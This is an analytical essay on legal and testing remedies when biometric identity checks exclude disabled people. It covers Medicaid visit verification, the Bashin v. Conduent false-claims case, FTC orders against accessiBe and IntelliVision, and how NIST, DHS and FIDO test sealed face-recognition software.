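Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, pays carers to help disabled people at home with tasks such as washing and dressing. In 2016 Congress required states to log these visits electronically, with the aim of reducing fraud. Personal care accounted for 12% of the cases that state Medicaid fraud units investigated in 2015, according to MACPAC's *Electronic Visit Verification for Personal Care Services* (2019).

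Carers typically record the start and end of each visit on a phone or similar device. The law requires a record of where the visit took place but does not mention satellite tracking or biometrics, according to The Mighty (2022), a health and disability site. Vendors promoted both, along with cameras and audio recording, and charged more for systems with these features, according to the Disability Visibility Project's *Electronic Visit Verification (EVV) Is Here* (2019). The vendor Sandata proposed using facial data in California to confirm the identity of carers and clients. It did not explain how, when or why it would use the data, according to Data & Society's *When Verification is Also Surveillance*. Other systems use fingerprint scanners or voice recognition.

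There is little evidence on who fails these biometric checks. The Mighty (2018) reported that the new devices were hard to use for people with hearing, visual and cognitive disabilities, many of whom had managed well with paper timesheets. Mankoff and colleagues mention that new billing procedures for home care in California forced people to use inaccessible phone or online checks. Both accounts describe problems with the interface, and neither gives an error rate. A client with slurred speech might well fail a voice check, and the carer might fail it too. If the carer goes unpaid as a result, the client may soon lose that carer.

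In 2019 California worked with disability advocates to build a gentler alternative, based on the electronic timesheets that carers already used. According to Disability Rights California's *DRC Position on Electronic Visit Verification (EVV)*, the federal Medicaid agency first indicated that this system would satisfy the law but later changed its position.

Disability organisations had objected from the beginning, more to surveillance than to inaccessible design. Before the law passed, the National Council on Independent Living's *NCIL Position Opposing Electronic Visit Verification* called the requirement "little more than a handout to EVV companies". Another disability rights group, DREDF (2018), feared an atmosphere of "house arrest", because carers usually had to check in from the client's home even though they might also help the client at work or school. The Mighty (2019) reported that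 some systems flagged visits that began or ended away from the home. The council later backed Representative Diana DeGette's draft bill to restrict tracking and biometrics, and The Advocacy Monitor urged readers to support it. Vendors formed a trade association, partly in response to the campaign.

The campaign did not end the mandate, so states still have to buy or build a system or lose some federal Medicaid money. The health department's postponed rule on accessible apps probably covers the ones Medicaid clients have to use, but it won't apply before May 2027. There seems to be no national count of how many clients now have to give a face or voice sample.

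### Which pressure moved the vendors?

ID.me changed fastest when it was publicly about to lose a large customer. It had known about the long waits for months, and had responded by abolishing appointments. Once the IRS turned against face recognition, the company found a way within a day for people to verify their identity without a selfie. The effects of bad publicity and the threatened loss are hard to separate because the two came so close together. The home care case suggests that publicity alone has little effect, because vendors lost few customers despite years of protest when the states had to keep buying.

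Losing customers can also lead a service to adopt biometrics. GSA added face matching to Login.gov after the IRS chose a different service and other agencies complained that Login.gov did not meet the federal standard. Vendors and integrators respond to what their customers want, and in these cases the customers wanted security and, after the outcry, privacy.

The IRS used its contract to make privacy promises enforceable. It wrote 12 privacy directives into its orders, including one to delete biometric data within 24 to 48 hours, and sent staff to an ID.me site in Virginia to inspect the deletion code. ID.me objected that the directives had weakened its defences against fraud, but accepted them. An agency can therefore impose detailed terms on a biometric vendor and check its software. The IRS could have demanded failure rates for disabled taxpayers in the same way.

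Disability law played almost no visible part in any of the three cases, though it can apply to this kind of fault. A blind person in Oklahoma complained about the state's mobile ID app, which required photos of both sides of an ID card and a selfie taken by connecting dots on the screen with head and eye movements. The Justice Department found the app inaccessible, according to Equal Entry's *States Need to Pay Attention to Oklahoma Mobile ID App Accessibility Court*. The National Federation of the Blind has sued the Justice and health departments for delaying their web and app accessibility rules, which would make such complaints easier to win.

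## Can a vendor be punished for false claims about accessibility?

A vendor that lies about accessibility to win government money can be sued for fraud. If it misleads its customers, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, can take action against it. Both kinds of law apply directly to vendors, which disability law seldom does. But no court seems to have applied either to the vendor of a biometric system that shut disabled people out, and the closest precedent concerns campsite booking.

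### Bashin v. Conduent

In January 2015 California's parks department invited bids for a new reservation website, which had to meet WCAG 2.0 at level AA from the day it opened to the public. A Xerox subsidiary won the contract, worth an estimated $66 million, and in 2017 became part of a new company, Conduent. A subcontractor, US eDirect, helped develop the site.

TRE Legal Practice's *Second Amended Complaint for Violations of the California False Claims Act*, filed in July 2019, gives the plaintiff's account of what went wrong. The bid assured the department that accessibility guidelines were "embedded in our design team culture" and that the company tested throughout the design process. In practice, the company relied on two automated checkers, which found no errors, and left accessibility out of both formal rounds of testing before launch. When the department asked about this gap in March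 2017, the project manager replied that the company would rerun an automated check once the site's features were final, and the department accepted the answer.

The site opened on 1 August 2017. Bryan Bashin, a blind man who camps several times a year, could not use it with his screen reader. Many pages had no titles or headings, and some buttons had missing or wrong labels. Bookings for the most popular campsites opened at 8 a.m. six months ahead, and the sites often filled quickly. The sighted friend who sometimes helped Bashin on weekdays was free only after 6.30 p.m.

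Bashin sued in January 2018 under California's False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the state's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. He argued that Conduent implied, with every invoice it sent, that the site met the contract's requirements. By the end of 2018, Conduent had sent at least 16 invoices and the state had paid at least $10 million. Bashin also sued in his own name under the Unruh Act, California's civil rights law. According to Relman Colfax (2023), one of the firms that represented him, he had shown his evidence to state officials, who declined to litigate the fraud claims themselves. LexBlog reports that his lawyers knew of no earlier disability case that used a state False Claims Act in this way.

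Conduent asked the court to dismiss the case, but Judge Brad Seligman refused in Alameda County Superior Court's *Demurrer to Complaint Overruled* (2019). At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a violation. Seligman found that Bashin had described the alleged fraud in enough detail, including who had made the promises and to whom.

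Seligman's ruling on the civil rights claim may matter more for biometrics. Conduent pointed out that Title II of the ADA binds only governments. He relied instead on a different part of the act, which forbids anyone from interfering with another person's rights under the act. He called the interference "manifest" because the website provided access to a public benefit and blind people could not use it. If a vendor's face check keeps someone out of a state benefits system, that person could make the same argument against the vendor. The argument would be risky because it rests on one trial judge's preliminary ruling, which other courts don't have to follow.

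Conduent also argued that Bashin could have phoned its call centre. Seligman was not persuaded, because the centre was open only from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. and the website was available 24 hours a day.

A second attempt to have the case dismissed failed too, and after more than two years of evidence-gathering and mediation the parties settled. Judge Evelio Grillo approved the deal on 8 November 2023. The *Settlement Agreement and Release of Claims* divides $2.05 million as follows:

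| Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|
| $1,750,000 | Bashin's civil rights claim, and his lawyers' fees under both laws |
| $162,500 | California's share of the false-claims settlement |
| $87,500 | Bashin's share of the false-claims settlement (35%) |
| $50,000 | An accessibility audit of the website |

The fraud claim therefore cost the companies $250,000, about 2.5% of what the state had allegedly paid by the end of 2018. The agreement doesn't split the $1.75 million between Bashin and his lawyers, but most of it probably went to legal fees. This suggests that a long lawsuit is a bigger financial risk to a vendor than the fraud payment.

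In the repair terms, US eDirect in effect agreed to deliver what the state had originally ordered. Prime Access Consulting would audit the site under the parks department's direction, and US eDirect would then fix the problems "within a commercially reasonable timeframe". The agreement sets no deadline and doesn't require anyone to test the repaired site with disabled users, though the court can enforce the terms for as long as the contract lasts.

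Conduent and US eDirect denied breaking any law, and the case ended before any court decided whether they had. It also concerned a website, where an expert can find an unlabelled button and identify the WCAG rule it breaks. No such rule limits how many faces a biometric check may reject, so a similar suit over a face check would depend much more on exactly what the vendor had promised.

### A false promise about a face check

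The federal False Claims Act works much the same way. In *United States of America, ex rel, Brook Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group*, federal appeals judge Willett (2026) writes that the Act "deputizes private citizens" to sue for the government but leaves the government in control. A company that loses must pay three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim.

Suppose a vendor sells a federal benefits agency a face check for $6 million and bills for it in 24 monthly invoices. In its bid, the vendor certifies that the product meets the 508 Standards and that people with facial paralysis pass as often as everyone else. In the vendor's only trial, 12 of 40 people with facial paralysis failed the check. A plaintiff would have to prove four things.

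The act covers only claims for government money, and each of the 24 invoices is one. A vendor that sells through an integrator doesn't invoice the government, but it is still liable if its false statement causes the integrator to submit a false claim. The act doesn't apply if the customer is a bank spending its own money.

The claim must also be false. The statement about facial paralysis is false, since almost a third of those tested failed. The statement about the 508 Standards may well be true, since a PIN pad is enough to satisfy 403.1. If the vendor had written only that its product was "accessible", it could argue that the word was too vague to be false. The plaintiff's case is therefore strongest where the vendor made a specific promise that went beyond the standards.

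The vendor must have known that the claim was false, or have deliberately or recklessly avoided finding out. The trial results would show actual knowledge. A vendor that had run no trial might still be liable, because certifying a pass rate that nobody has measured looks reckless. An honest mistake, such as a sincere belief that 403.1 doesn't cover phone apps, doesn't meet this standard. That reading is reasonable, but the Supreme Court held in *SuperValu* (2023) that the defendant's actual beliefs count, so the defence would fail if internal emails showed that the vendor's own staff thought the rule did apply.

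Lastly, the falsehood must be material, meaning it could naturally influence the decision to pay. This is probably the hardest element to prove.

If the plaintiff succeeds, the damages depend on what the faulty product was worth. If the agency would have paid only $4 million had it known the truth, it lost $2 million, and the vendor owes $6 million plus 24 penalties. The agency could argue for more if it had to replace the product.

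Courts also require fraud plaintiffs to give specifics, so someone has to find the evidence. Bashin's lawyers could quote from bid documents and from an email between the company and the department. Someone who has just been rejected by a face check has no such evidence. The person most likely to bring a case about a face check is an employee of the vendor who has seen the test results. Under the federal act, a private plaintiff can receive up to 30% of the money recovered, which gives such an employee a reason to come forward.

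### When the agency knows and keeps paying

The leading case on materiality is *Universal Health Services v. Escobar*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2016. A Massachusetts mental health clinic had billed Medicaid for treatment by staff who lacked the required licences or supervision. A teenage patient had a bad reaction to a prescribed drug and later died of a seizure. The patient's parents sued under the False Claims Act.

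The court accepted that a bill can be fraudulent because of what it leaves out. The clinic's bills named specific kinds of treatment and so implied that qualified people had provided them. But the court set a demanding test for materiality. A requirement isn't material merely because the contract labels it a condition of payment, or because the government could have refused to pay. Evidence that the government usually refuses to pay when a supplier breaks the requirement helps show that it is material, but if the government pays in full despite actually knowing about the violation, that is very strong evidence that the requirement isn't material.

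This would have been a serious problem for Bashin if his case had gone to trial and the court had followed *Escobar*, as California courts often follow federal decisions. The payments he challenged ran from 26 December 2017 to 28 December 2018, so the state probably made most of them after he had sued. His lawyers alleged, however, that the department lacked the expertise to judge the site and relied on Conduent's assurances. The contract also made accessibility mandatory and let the department charge up to $10,000 for each day that the site fell short. But the department had apparently collected none of this money by July 2019, when the charges could have reached about $7 million. Conduent could have cited this as proof that accessibility mattered little to the department.

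Agencies often have a good reason to keep paying. An agency that stops paying for its only identity check may have to stop taking applications, which would hurt far more people than the faulty check does. Some courts allow for this. In *Campie v. Gilead* (2017), a federal appeals court reasoned that the government may leave a drug on the market for reasons that have nothing to do with whether the maker's violations were important. *Escobar* also refers to actual knowledge, and a user's complaint or even a lawsuit doesn't prove to an agency that its vendor has lied.

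Many agencies will never learn of a product's faults, because they often accept products without testing them. An agency that tests its face check, finds that it rejects people with facial paralysis and keeps paying is in a worse legal position than one that never tested it. The agency can reduce this risk by objecting in writing, setting a deadline and withholding part of each payment until the vendor repairs the fault. An agency that bought the product under a "best meets" exemption knew from the start that it fell short, so a fraud claim about the faults the agency recorded would almost certainly fail.

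### Can private people still bring these suits?

For now, private plaintiffs can sue on the government's behalf under the False Claims Act. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida ruled that these suits, known as *qui tam* suits, violate the Constitution because people who sue for the government act as federal officers, whom the Constitution requires the government to appoint. A federal appeals court set that ruling aside on 1 September 2026 in *Zafirov*. Seyfarth's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of False Claims Act Qui Tam Provisions* (2026) reports that the court held these plaintiffs are not officers because they don't hold a continuing position, and that four other appeals courts had already rejected the same challenge.

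The dispute isn't over. Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions* (2026) explains that the appeals court sent two further questions back to the Florida judge: whether private suits take away power the Constitution gives the president, and whether they conflict with the president's duty to see that the laws are carried out. Similar cases are pending in two other appeals courts, according to Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause*. Miller & Chevalier's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of False Claims Act Qui Tam Provisions* notes that three Supreme Court justices have raised concerns about these suits. If the Supreme Court struck them down, only the government could bring federal False Claims Act cases. State laws such as California's should survive, because the challenge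 is about the president's powers.

The government can also end a private suit it opposes. The case in which Willett wrote concerned Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trials. The government first declined to join the suit but later stepped in to have it dismissed, arguing, among other things, that it conflicted with federal health policy and would be a burden to litigate. The appeals court upheld the dismissal on 13 November 2026. The government could make similar arguments against a suit targeting the vendor of an identity check that several agencies depend on.

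### The FTC's orders against accessiBe and IntelliVision

Under consumer-protection law, the FTC can act against any company that deceives its buyers, whether or not they are government agencies. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. It has used this power once against a company that sold accessibility products and once against one that sold face recognition.

accessiBe sold a plug-in that a website owner could install for $490 a year. It advertised that the software's AI would make any website comply with WCAG within 48 hours. The FTC's *Complaint* against the company describes websites where the plug-in was running but keyboard users still got stuck in a form, or where a screen reader would announce a picture of steak as brown bread. accessiBe's own testers had found errors on nearly every site they checked. The FTC also alleged that the company had paid for reviews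 that looked independent, including $1,900 for one blog post.

The FTC's *Decision and Order*, which became final in April 2025, required accessiBe to pay $1 million. The company may no longer claim that its product makes websites comply with WCAG unless it has competent and reliable evidence. The order lasts at least 20 years, and the FTC put the maximum penalty for each later violation at $51,744. accessiBe neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

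The order doesn't require accessiBe to improve the plug-in. It provides refunds to the website owners who bought the plug-in, but no compensation for the disabled people who could not use those owners' sites. The National Federation of the Blind still supported the order. Another commenter asked for a larger payment, which the FTC (2025) refused because it considered the order comprehensive enough overall.

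IntelliVision makes face recognition software for products such as home alarm systems. It advertised that the software had "zero gender or racial bias", was trained on millions of faces and had an anti-spoofing feature that no photo or video could fool. According to the FTC's *Complaint* against it, the company had trained the software on about 100,000 people and then generated variants of their pictures. It also told trade customers that its accuracy was among the highest on the market, but in NIST's public tests as of December 2023, its algorithms were not among the best 100 at avoiding false rejections. Their error rates also varied with sex and region of birth.

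Bloomberg Law's *FTC Settles IntelliVision Deceptive Facial Recognition Claims* (2025) reported that the FTC made its order against IntelliVision final in January 2025. The company paid nothing and, like accessiBe, did not admit wrongdoing. The FTC's *Decision and Order* forbids IntelliVision to make claims about accuracy, lack of bias or the detection of spoofing unless competent testing supports them, and requires it to keep records of the tests. The order mentions gender, ethnicity and skin tone but not disability, though its general ban on false claims about accuracy would cover a statement that the software works equally well for people with facial differences. The ban also covers claims about how accurately the software detects a live person, which could include how often it rejects real people who can't blink.

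The case against IntelliVision was easier to build because NIST had already published results by sex and region of birth. Without similar public results for disabled users, the FTC would have to commission tests or obtain the vendor's own test results.

Ferguson (2024), who chaired the commission by the time it completed the accessiBe order, explained his vote in the IntelliVision case in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*. He declined to decide that an unbiased system must have equal error rates for every group. But IntelliVision had chosen the word "bias" without defining it, so in his view it had to be able to support every reasonable interpretation. By his reasoning, a vendor that advertises a face check as "accessible to everyone" can't defend itself by showing only that a screen reader can read the buttons. A reasonable buyer might also take the phrase to mean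 that the check accepts disabled people's faces, and the vendor would need evidence for that too.

### The vendor that promises nothing

Fraud and advertising law punish deception, so a vendor can largely avoid them by saying little. If IntelliVision had sold the same software without boasting about it, the FTC would have had no case on these grounds. A vendor of face checks can likewise publish an accurate overall rejection rate, fill in its conformance report truthfully and never mention the disabled people its product rejects.

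A vendor can sometimes be liable for what it leaves out. *Escobar* covers misleading half-truths, so a vendor that bills an agency for verifying "all eligible applicants" while hiding that a whole group can't pass might be liable. The FTC can also act against unfair practices, even if no one made a false statement. To be unfair, a practice must cause substantial harm that people can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The FTC banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years over allegations that it had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent harm to consumers. But Rite Aid was using the technology, not selling it, and the FTC does not appear to have brought an unfairness case against a vendor because its product rejected disabled people.

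Buyers can make it harder for vendors to stay silent about accessibility. An agency can require each bidder either to give its failure rates among people with particular conditions or to write "not measured". A vendor that knowingly gave a false figure would risk a fraud suit, and an agency that was told "not measured" would at least know to run its own tests before signing. A bank could ask the same question, but if the answer proved false, it would have to sue for breach of contract or complain to the FTC.

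## Can accessibility be tested when the technology is secret?

A buyer can measure how often a face check rejects disabled people without seeing the vendor's code. The buyer needs the vendor's help mainly to learn why the check rejects them and to fix it. Secrecy is therefore a smaller obstacle to enforcement than the lack of public results. The leading public tests don't report results for disabled people, although they could without seeing the code.

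### What outsiders can and can't see

A disability organisation that wants to test a bank's face check can recruit people with facial paralysis and ask each of them to try to open an account. Observers count the failures to enrol and the false rejections, and time each attempt. The organisation can then send everyone who fails to the fallback and record who eventually gets an account.

Researchers already test biometric systems whose workings are secret. The study of face recognition and Down syndrome included two commercial algorithms. GSA asked volunteers to photograph an ID and take a selfie on five versions of an identity check, and counted how often each version rejected real people with valid IDs. It planned to compare the average rejection rate with the rates for groups defined by traits such as race and gender, and could have included disability.

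Testers have to use their own names in a live identity check, and repeated failures may lock them out or mark them as suspected fraudsters. Some software licences also forbid customers from publishing test results. A deployer can avoid both problems by setting up a test version of the service and refusing licences that restrict publication. The results may still go out of date quickly, because the vendor can change the software at any time.

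Outsiders usually can't see the training data, the threshold, the rules for discarding unusual samples or the error logs. Without the training data, they can't tell whether the software has ever processed a face with a cleft lip. If they don't know the threshold, they also can't tell whether loosening it would let more disabled people through, or how many more impostors it would admit.

The rules for discarding samples may matter most. Mankoff and colleagues warn that software that removes outliers, in training or in use, can wrongly exclude people who are rare in the data. A face check may do this when it rejects an image for poor quality before trying to match it. Singal (2026), in *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores*, reports that in tests by NIST, Homeland Security and the UN refugee agency, poor quality scores did not always predict matching failures, so some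 rejected images might have matched. A vendor can find out by turning off the quality rule and running the matcher on those images, but an outsider sees only a request to take another picture.

A deployer can be in a better position if its contract gives it access to the logs, a say over the threshold and notice of updates. Without these terms, a deployer knows little more about the system than the customers it turns away.

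### Which duties secrecy blocks

| Duty | Evidence needed | Does secrecy block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Offer another way in (403.1) | A look at the product | No |
| Make instructions and controls usable (WCAG) | A trial with a screen reader or similar aid | No |
| Avoid screening out disabled people (ADA) | The refused person's experience, or a trial | Rarely |
| Meet a failure rate promised in a contract | A trial with enough disabled testers | No, once testers have access |
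| Repair a fault in capture or matching | Logs, thresholds and capture rules | Yes, unless the vendor does the work |
| Tell the truth about earlier tests (fraud law) | The vendor's own records | Yes, until a court orders disclosure or an employee comes forward |

Under the ADA, a vendor's secrecy may hurt the deployer more than the person the deployer refused. The deployer will struggle to defend a strict threshold as necessary if the vendor won't disclose what the threshold is or how much fraud it prevents.

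Mankoff and colleagues argue that disabled people need transparency to enforce their rights in court. Their argument is most convincing for fraud claims, which depend on what the vendor knew, and for court orders to repair a product, since a judge can't easily supervise changes that nobody outside the company can inspect. It is less convincing for the basic question of whether a system excludes people.

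### How NIST tests sealed software

eu-LISA's *Independent Evaluation of Biometric Technology in the EU*, a policy brief from the agency that runs the EU's border databases, distinguishes three types of evaluation. A technology evaluation runs algorithms on stored images. A scenario evaluation has volunteers use a complete system in a simulated setting. An operational evaluation studies a system at a real site with its real users.

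NIST's main face recognition tests are technology evaluations that let vendors keep their code secret while the public learns how well it works. Under NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021), a developer sends compiled, encrypted software. NIST promises to protect it as proprietary information and not to share it without permission, but publishes all the results under the developer's name. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) call the software a "black-box recognition engine" in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions*. The software may not contact a server or adapt to the test images.

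These tests can't show whether a disabled person would get through a real identity check. They use existing photographs, so nobody has to find the camera, follow instructions or blink. The agreement also doesn't require the software to be on sale, so a vendor can submit a version that no customer uses.

The photographs also have no accompanying information about disability. For its 2019 study of demographic differences, NIST used 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people from the State Department, Homeland Security and the FBI, with records of age, sex and either race or country of birth. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, which reports more recent results, compares five age groups, two sexes and five regions of birth. To add disability, NIST would need new images from volunteers who describe their own conditions, because many disabilities don't show in a photograph and staff would misjudge others.

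NIST notes that false rejections rise when nobody adjusts the camera for very tall or short people, because it then captures their faces at an angle. The same would presumably happen to a wheelchair user in front of a fixed camera.

NIST can change the conditions for entering its tests. In October 2026, it began requiring new entrants to its test of finding a face among many to reach a minimum accuracy in comparing one face with another (Singal, 2026, *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*). If NIST had suitable images, it could make a test on disabled people's faces another condition of entry. Vendors might stay away, but many buyers expect to see a NIST result.

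### Homeland Security's volunteers

Homeland Security runs scenario evaluations at a test facility in Maryland. These come closer to a disabled user's experience because volunteers take the pictures themselves. In a presentation on the facility's work, Sirotin (2021) explains that the way a person's features interact with the camera can affect the image. He discusses race, gender, age and skin tone, but the same reasoning applies to a scar or a drooping eyelid.

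In the department's latest round, 1,632 volunteers used three smartphone models to test 16 vendors' systems, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Each system had to match a selfie to the photo on an official ID. Ten met all the minimum thresholds and five met the stricter goals. Some had trouble cropping the face from the ID before matching began, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. The programme's separate tests of liveness checks also rated speed and user satisfaction.

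Shufti, one of the five vendors that met the goals, says the department analysed results by age, sex, race and skin tone, and judged overall performance by the worst case instead of the average. That approach would also work well for disability, but the groups Shufti lists don't include disabled people.

The department also withholds vendors' names. Four of the five that met the goals have identified themselves, so buyers know most of the vendors that succeeded but not which ones did badly. Anonymity may persuade more vendors to take part, though NIST attracts plenty without it. The department also didn't release detailed results for the part of an earlier programme that checked whether IDs were genuine, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*.

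Good results at a test facility may not carry over to a busy benefits office. *Beyond the algorithm* (Biometrics Institute, 2026) summarises a discussion in which experts from testing companies and a university said that differences between users and between devices can make accurate systems perform worse in the field. *Input wanted on draft standard update for operational biometric systems testing* (Burt, 2026) reports that the international committee on biometric standards has released a new working draft on testing systems in operation. Disability organisations could use the consultation on the draft to ask for separate results for disabled users.

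### What iProov's 0.14% means

iProov's 0.14% false rejection rate, which its certificate doesn't break down for people with facial differences, comes from a British laboratory, Ingenium Biometrics. The laboratory followed the FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2024). These rules have volunteers take selfies with the sealed product, and they count a transaction as a rejection if the software never captures a usable selfie. In this respect the figure is better than a pure matching rate, which leaves such people out.

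But the test is also kinder to the product than everyday use would be:

- The laboratory recruits by age, gender and skin tone, with no quota for disability.
- Testers already know how the system works, and they may practise before the test.
- The vendor chooses the threshold and how many attempts each person gets, and a check should take no more than 30 seconds.
- If the software can't get a usable reference from someone's ID after three tries, the laboratory recruits an additional person.
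- All the tests can take place in a single visit.

The last point matters for people whose faces are changing. Che describes an iPhone owner whose phone generally worked but had trouble at different stages of the owner's healing, which a one-day test would probably miss.

The FIDO Alliance's (2024) certificate doesn't list the number of testers. Level 1, which iProov received, requires at least 25 people making ten attempts each. A rejection rate of 0.14% could mean one rejection in 700 attempts (70 people making ten attempts each) or more rejections in a larger test. iProov (2024) announced "no less than 10,000 tests", but that total seems to include simulated attacks. If 2% of the population had a facial difference, a random group of 70 would have a 24% chance of including nobody with one.

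A buyer learns even less from the certificate level alone. A product passes Level 1 if the laboratory is 80% confident that its false rejection rate is below 7%. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Certified Products* lists a product from another vendor, Candour, that passed the same level with a rate of 4.40%, about 30 times iProov's.

One of the editors of the test rules works for iProov. Standards bodies need industry experts, and there is no sign that the rules favour the company. Still, eu-LISA warns that industry-led certification raises questions about conflicts of interest. It also complains that private laboratories keep their methods and data secret, although FIDO publishes its methods.

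FIDO's existing rules let a vendor pay for an optional test with at least 245 people, in which every age, gender and skin-tone group must have a false rejection rate below 6%. The vendor, the laboratory and FIDO can agree to examine other characteristics. iProov could therefore have its false rejection rate measured for people with facial differences without revealing its code. iProov (2025) advises buyers to check whether a product is accessible to disabled users, but the quarterly bias tests it describes cover age, gender and ethnicity.

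### How many testers would it take?

Suppose *n* people with facial paralysis try a face check and none fails. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance drops to 5% when *n* × *p* is about 3, so a tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below roughly 3/*n*. With 25 people the upper limit is 12%, and with 300 it is 1%. FIDO accepts 80% confidence, which lowers the upper limit to 1.61/*n*. For 25 people that is 6.4%, so a test of 25 people with no failures meets FIDO's 7% maximum.

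To compare two groups, a tester has to allow for chance in both. Suppose the true failure rates are 5% for people with facial paralysis and 1% for everyone else. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number needed in each group is about:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.99) ÷ (0.05 − 0.01)² ≈ 280

Each person should count only once, because repeated attempts by one person say little about other people.

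Showing that a product works badly takes far fewer testers than the hundreds a vendor would need to prove that it works well. If a face check fails 30% of people with facial paralysis, a test with 20 of them will produce at least three failures 96% of the time. If the true rate were 1%, three or more failures would happen in only about one in a thousand such tests. A small charity could therefore expose a serious fault. Some faults hardly need statistics. For example, a check that requires a blink will fail everyone who can't blink.

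It would make sense for vendors to pay for the large tests, because they can spread the cost over all their customers. Homeland Security could also learn something very cheaply by asking its volunteers about disability when they sign up. If 2% of the 1,632 volunteers had a facial difference, that would be about 33 people. If a system worked for all of them, the department could conclude only that its failure rate for this group was below about 9%, but a group this size would very likely be enough to detect a failure rate of 30%.

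### Rare conditions, combined impairments and privacy

A condition that affects one person in 100,000 affects about 3,400 people in the United States, so a trial with 300 participants would need almost one in eleven of them. Few could travel to the same laboratory, but FIDO's rules allow laboratories to test suitable software remotely, with participants using readily available phones while staff watch over a video call.

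Testers can also group people by what they can't do instead of by diagnosis. A liveness check that asks for a smile is likely to cause the same trouble for people with facial paralysis from a stroke, an injury or a condition they were born with. But a good result for the whole group may hide one condition for which the product fails, so the laboratory should still look at each failure individually.

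Combined impairments are harder to test. Ten impairments make 45 pairs, and testing 300 people for each pair would require 13,500 testers, which no vendor will do. A more realistic plan is to recruit some people with several impairments, watch where they get stuck, and make sure the fallback works for them. Mankoff and colleagues add that impairments change over time, so a person who passes this year may not pass next year.

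Testing also creates sensitive records. Mankoff and colleagues warn that people can lose insurance, medical care or a job if their disability data leaks. Removing names doesn't protect much when the record is a photograph of someone with a very rare condition. This is a good reason to keep the images secret, but not the results. Testers can disclose their condition to an independent laboratory, which gives the vendor only totals. FIDO's rules already forbid vendors to receive test images when software is tested under the laboratory's control. If a group is so small that even a total might identify someone, the laboratory can merge it with a similar group.

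Deployers can test accessibility without asking every customer about disability. They can record how many people fail the biometric check and how many of those get through using the fallback, and use volunteers to find out which groups have the most trouble.

### Do vendors need the secrecy?

Vendors' best reason for secrecy is preventing fraud, since someone who knows which signs of life a liveness check looks for can build a better fake. FIDO's test rules support this point by requiring laboratories to tailor some simulated attacks to the product's technology. Cryptographers prefer methods that stay secure when everyone knows how they work, but those methods rely on a secret key, which a liveness check doesn't have, and faces are easy to find online.

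The risk of spoofing justifies hiding the detection method, but not the failure rate for people with facial paralysis, because knowing that rate doesn't help anyone make a mask. Vendors already publish overall rejection rates and results against simulated attacks. A more serious objection is that a fraudster might learn that people who can't blink get an easier check and pretend to be one of them. But disabled people also have to know about an alternative to use it, so the deployer needs to make it secure even against fraudsters who know it exists.

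Vendors also keep their training data and algorithms secret because good ones cost a lot of money, and a rival who got them could save years of work. A bad test result is different, because it loses the vendor sales by showing customers how poorly the product works. Vendors also have to protect the privacy of the people whose faces are in the training data, but they could still publish how many of those people had a facial difference.

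Vendors also have a motive for secrecy that they are less likely to mention. A published failure rate could help disabled people sue deployers and help a whistleblower show that the company knew about a problem.

### Trade secrets and public records

Under federal law, information is a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it. Source code and training data will often qualify, and a vendor might also claim that its unpublished test results do. But the law doesn't forbid independent discovery, so a tester who measures the failure rate of a lawfully obtained product hasn't stolen a secret. A licence may still restrict publication of the results. In a lawsuit, a judge can order a company to show its trade secrets to the other side's lawyers and experts, who must keep them confidential.

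Someone who hasn't sued can try requesting federal records under the Freedom of Information Act. The act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information that an agency obtained from somebody else. For decades, if a company had been required to submit information, courts generally let an agency withhold it only if its release was likely to cause substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get such information in future.

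The Supreme Court rejected the competitive-harm test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store received in food stamps. The Court ruled that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and gives it to the government with an assurance of privacy. Three justices would still have required genuine harm.

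Since that decision, a vendor that gives an agency its failure rates for disabled users in confidence has a good chance of keeping them from the public. An agency can prevent this by announcing in the solicitation that it will publish the figures. Requesters can also cite a 2016 amendment that requires agencies to foresee some harm from disclosure before they withhold a record, although courts have disagreed about what counts as harm for commercial information. The exemption also generally doesn't cover information the agency produced itself, such as its own count of people rejected at its kiosks. But if only the vendor has the logs, the agency may have no record to release.

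### The Idaho budget formula

Idaho's Medicaid programme used a formula to set individual budgets for adults with developmental disabilities, and many saw their budgets fall. The state at first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret, but disabled people obtained it by suing the state in *K.W. v. Armstrong*. Their experts found serious flaws. The state had built the formula on a small part of its historical records, having discarded most of them because data were missing or implausible. In 2016 a federal judge ruled that the budget system was too unreliable to satisfy the constitutional right to due process, and that the state had not given people enough information to challenge their budgets.

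The case helps people whom a face check has locked out of a public benefit, but not a bank's customers, because due process binds only governments. Idaho had also developed the formula itself, so it had no vendor's secrets to protect. A 2017 case did involve a vendor's secrets, because Houston's school district judged its teachers by scores that a private company calculated with secret software. The judge let the teachers' due process claim proceed, reasoning that if the district could not use the secret scores fairly, the remedy was to stop using them, and the company could keep its secrets. By the same reasoning, a court could order an agency to stop relying on a face check without ordering the vendor to reveal how it works.

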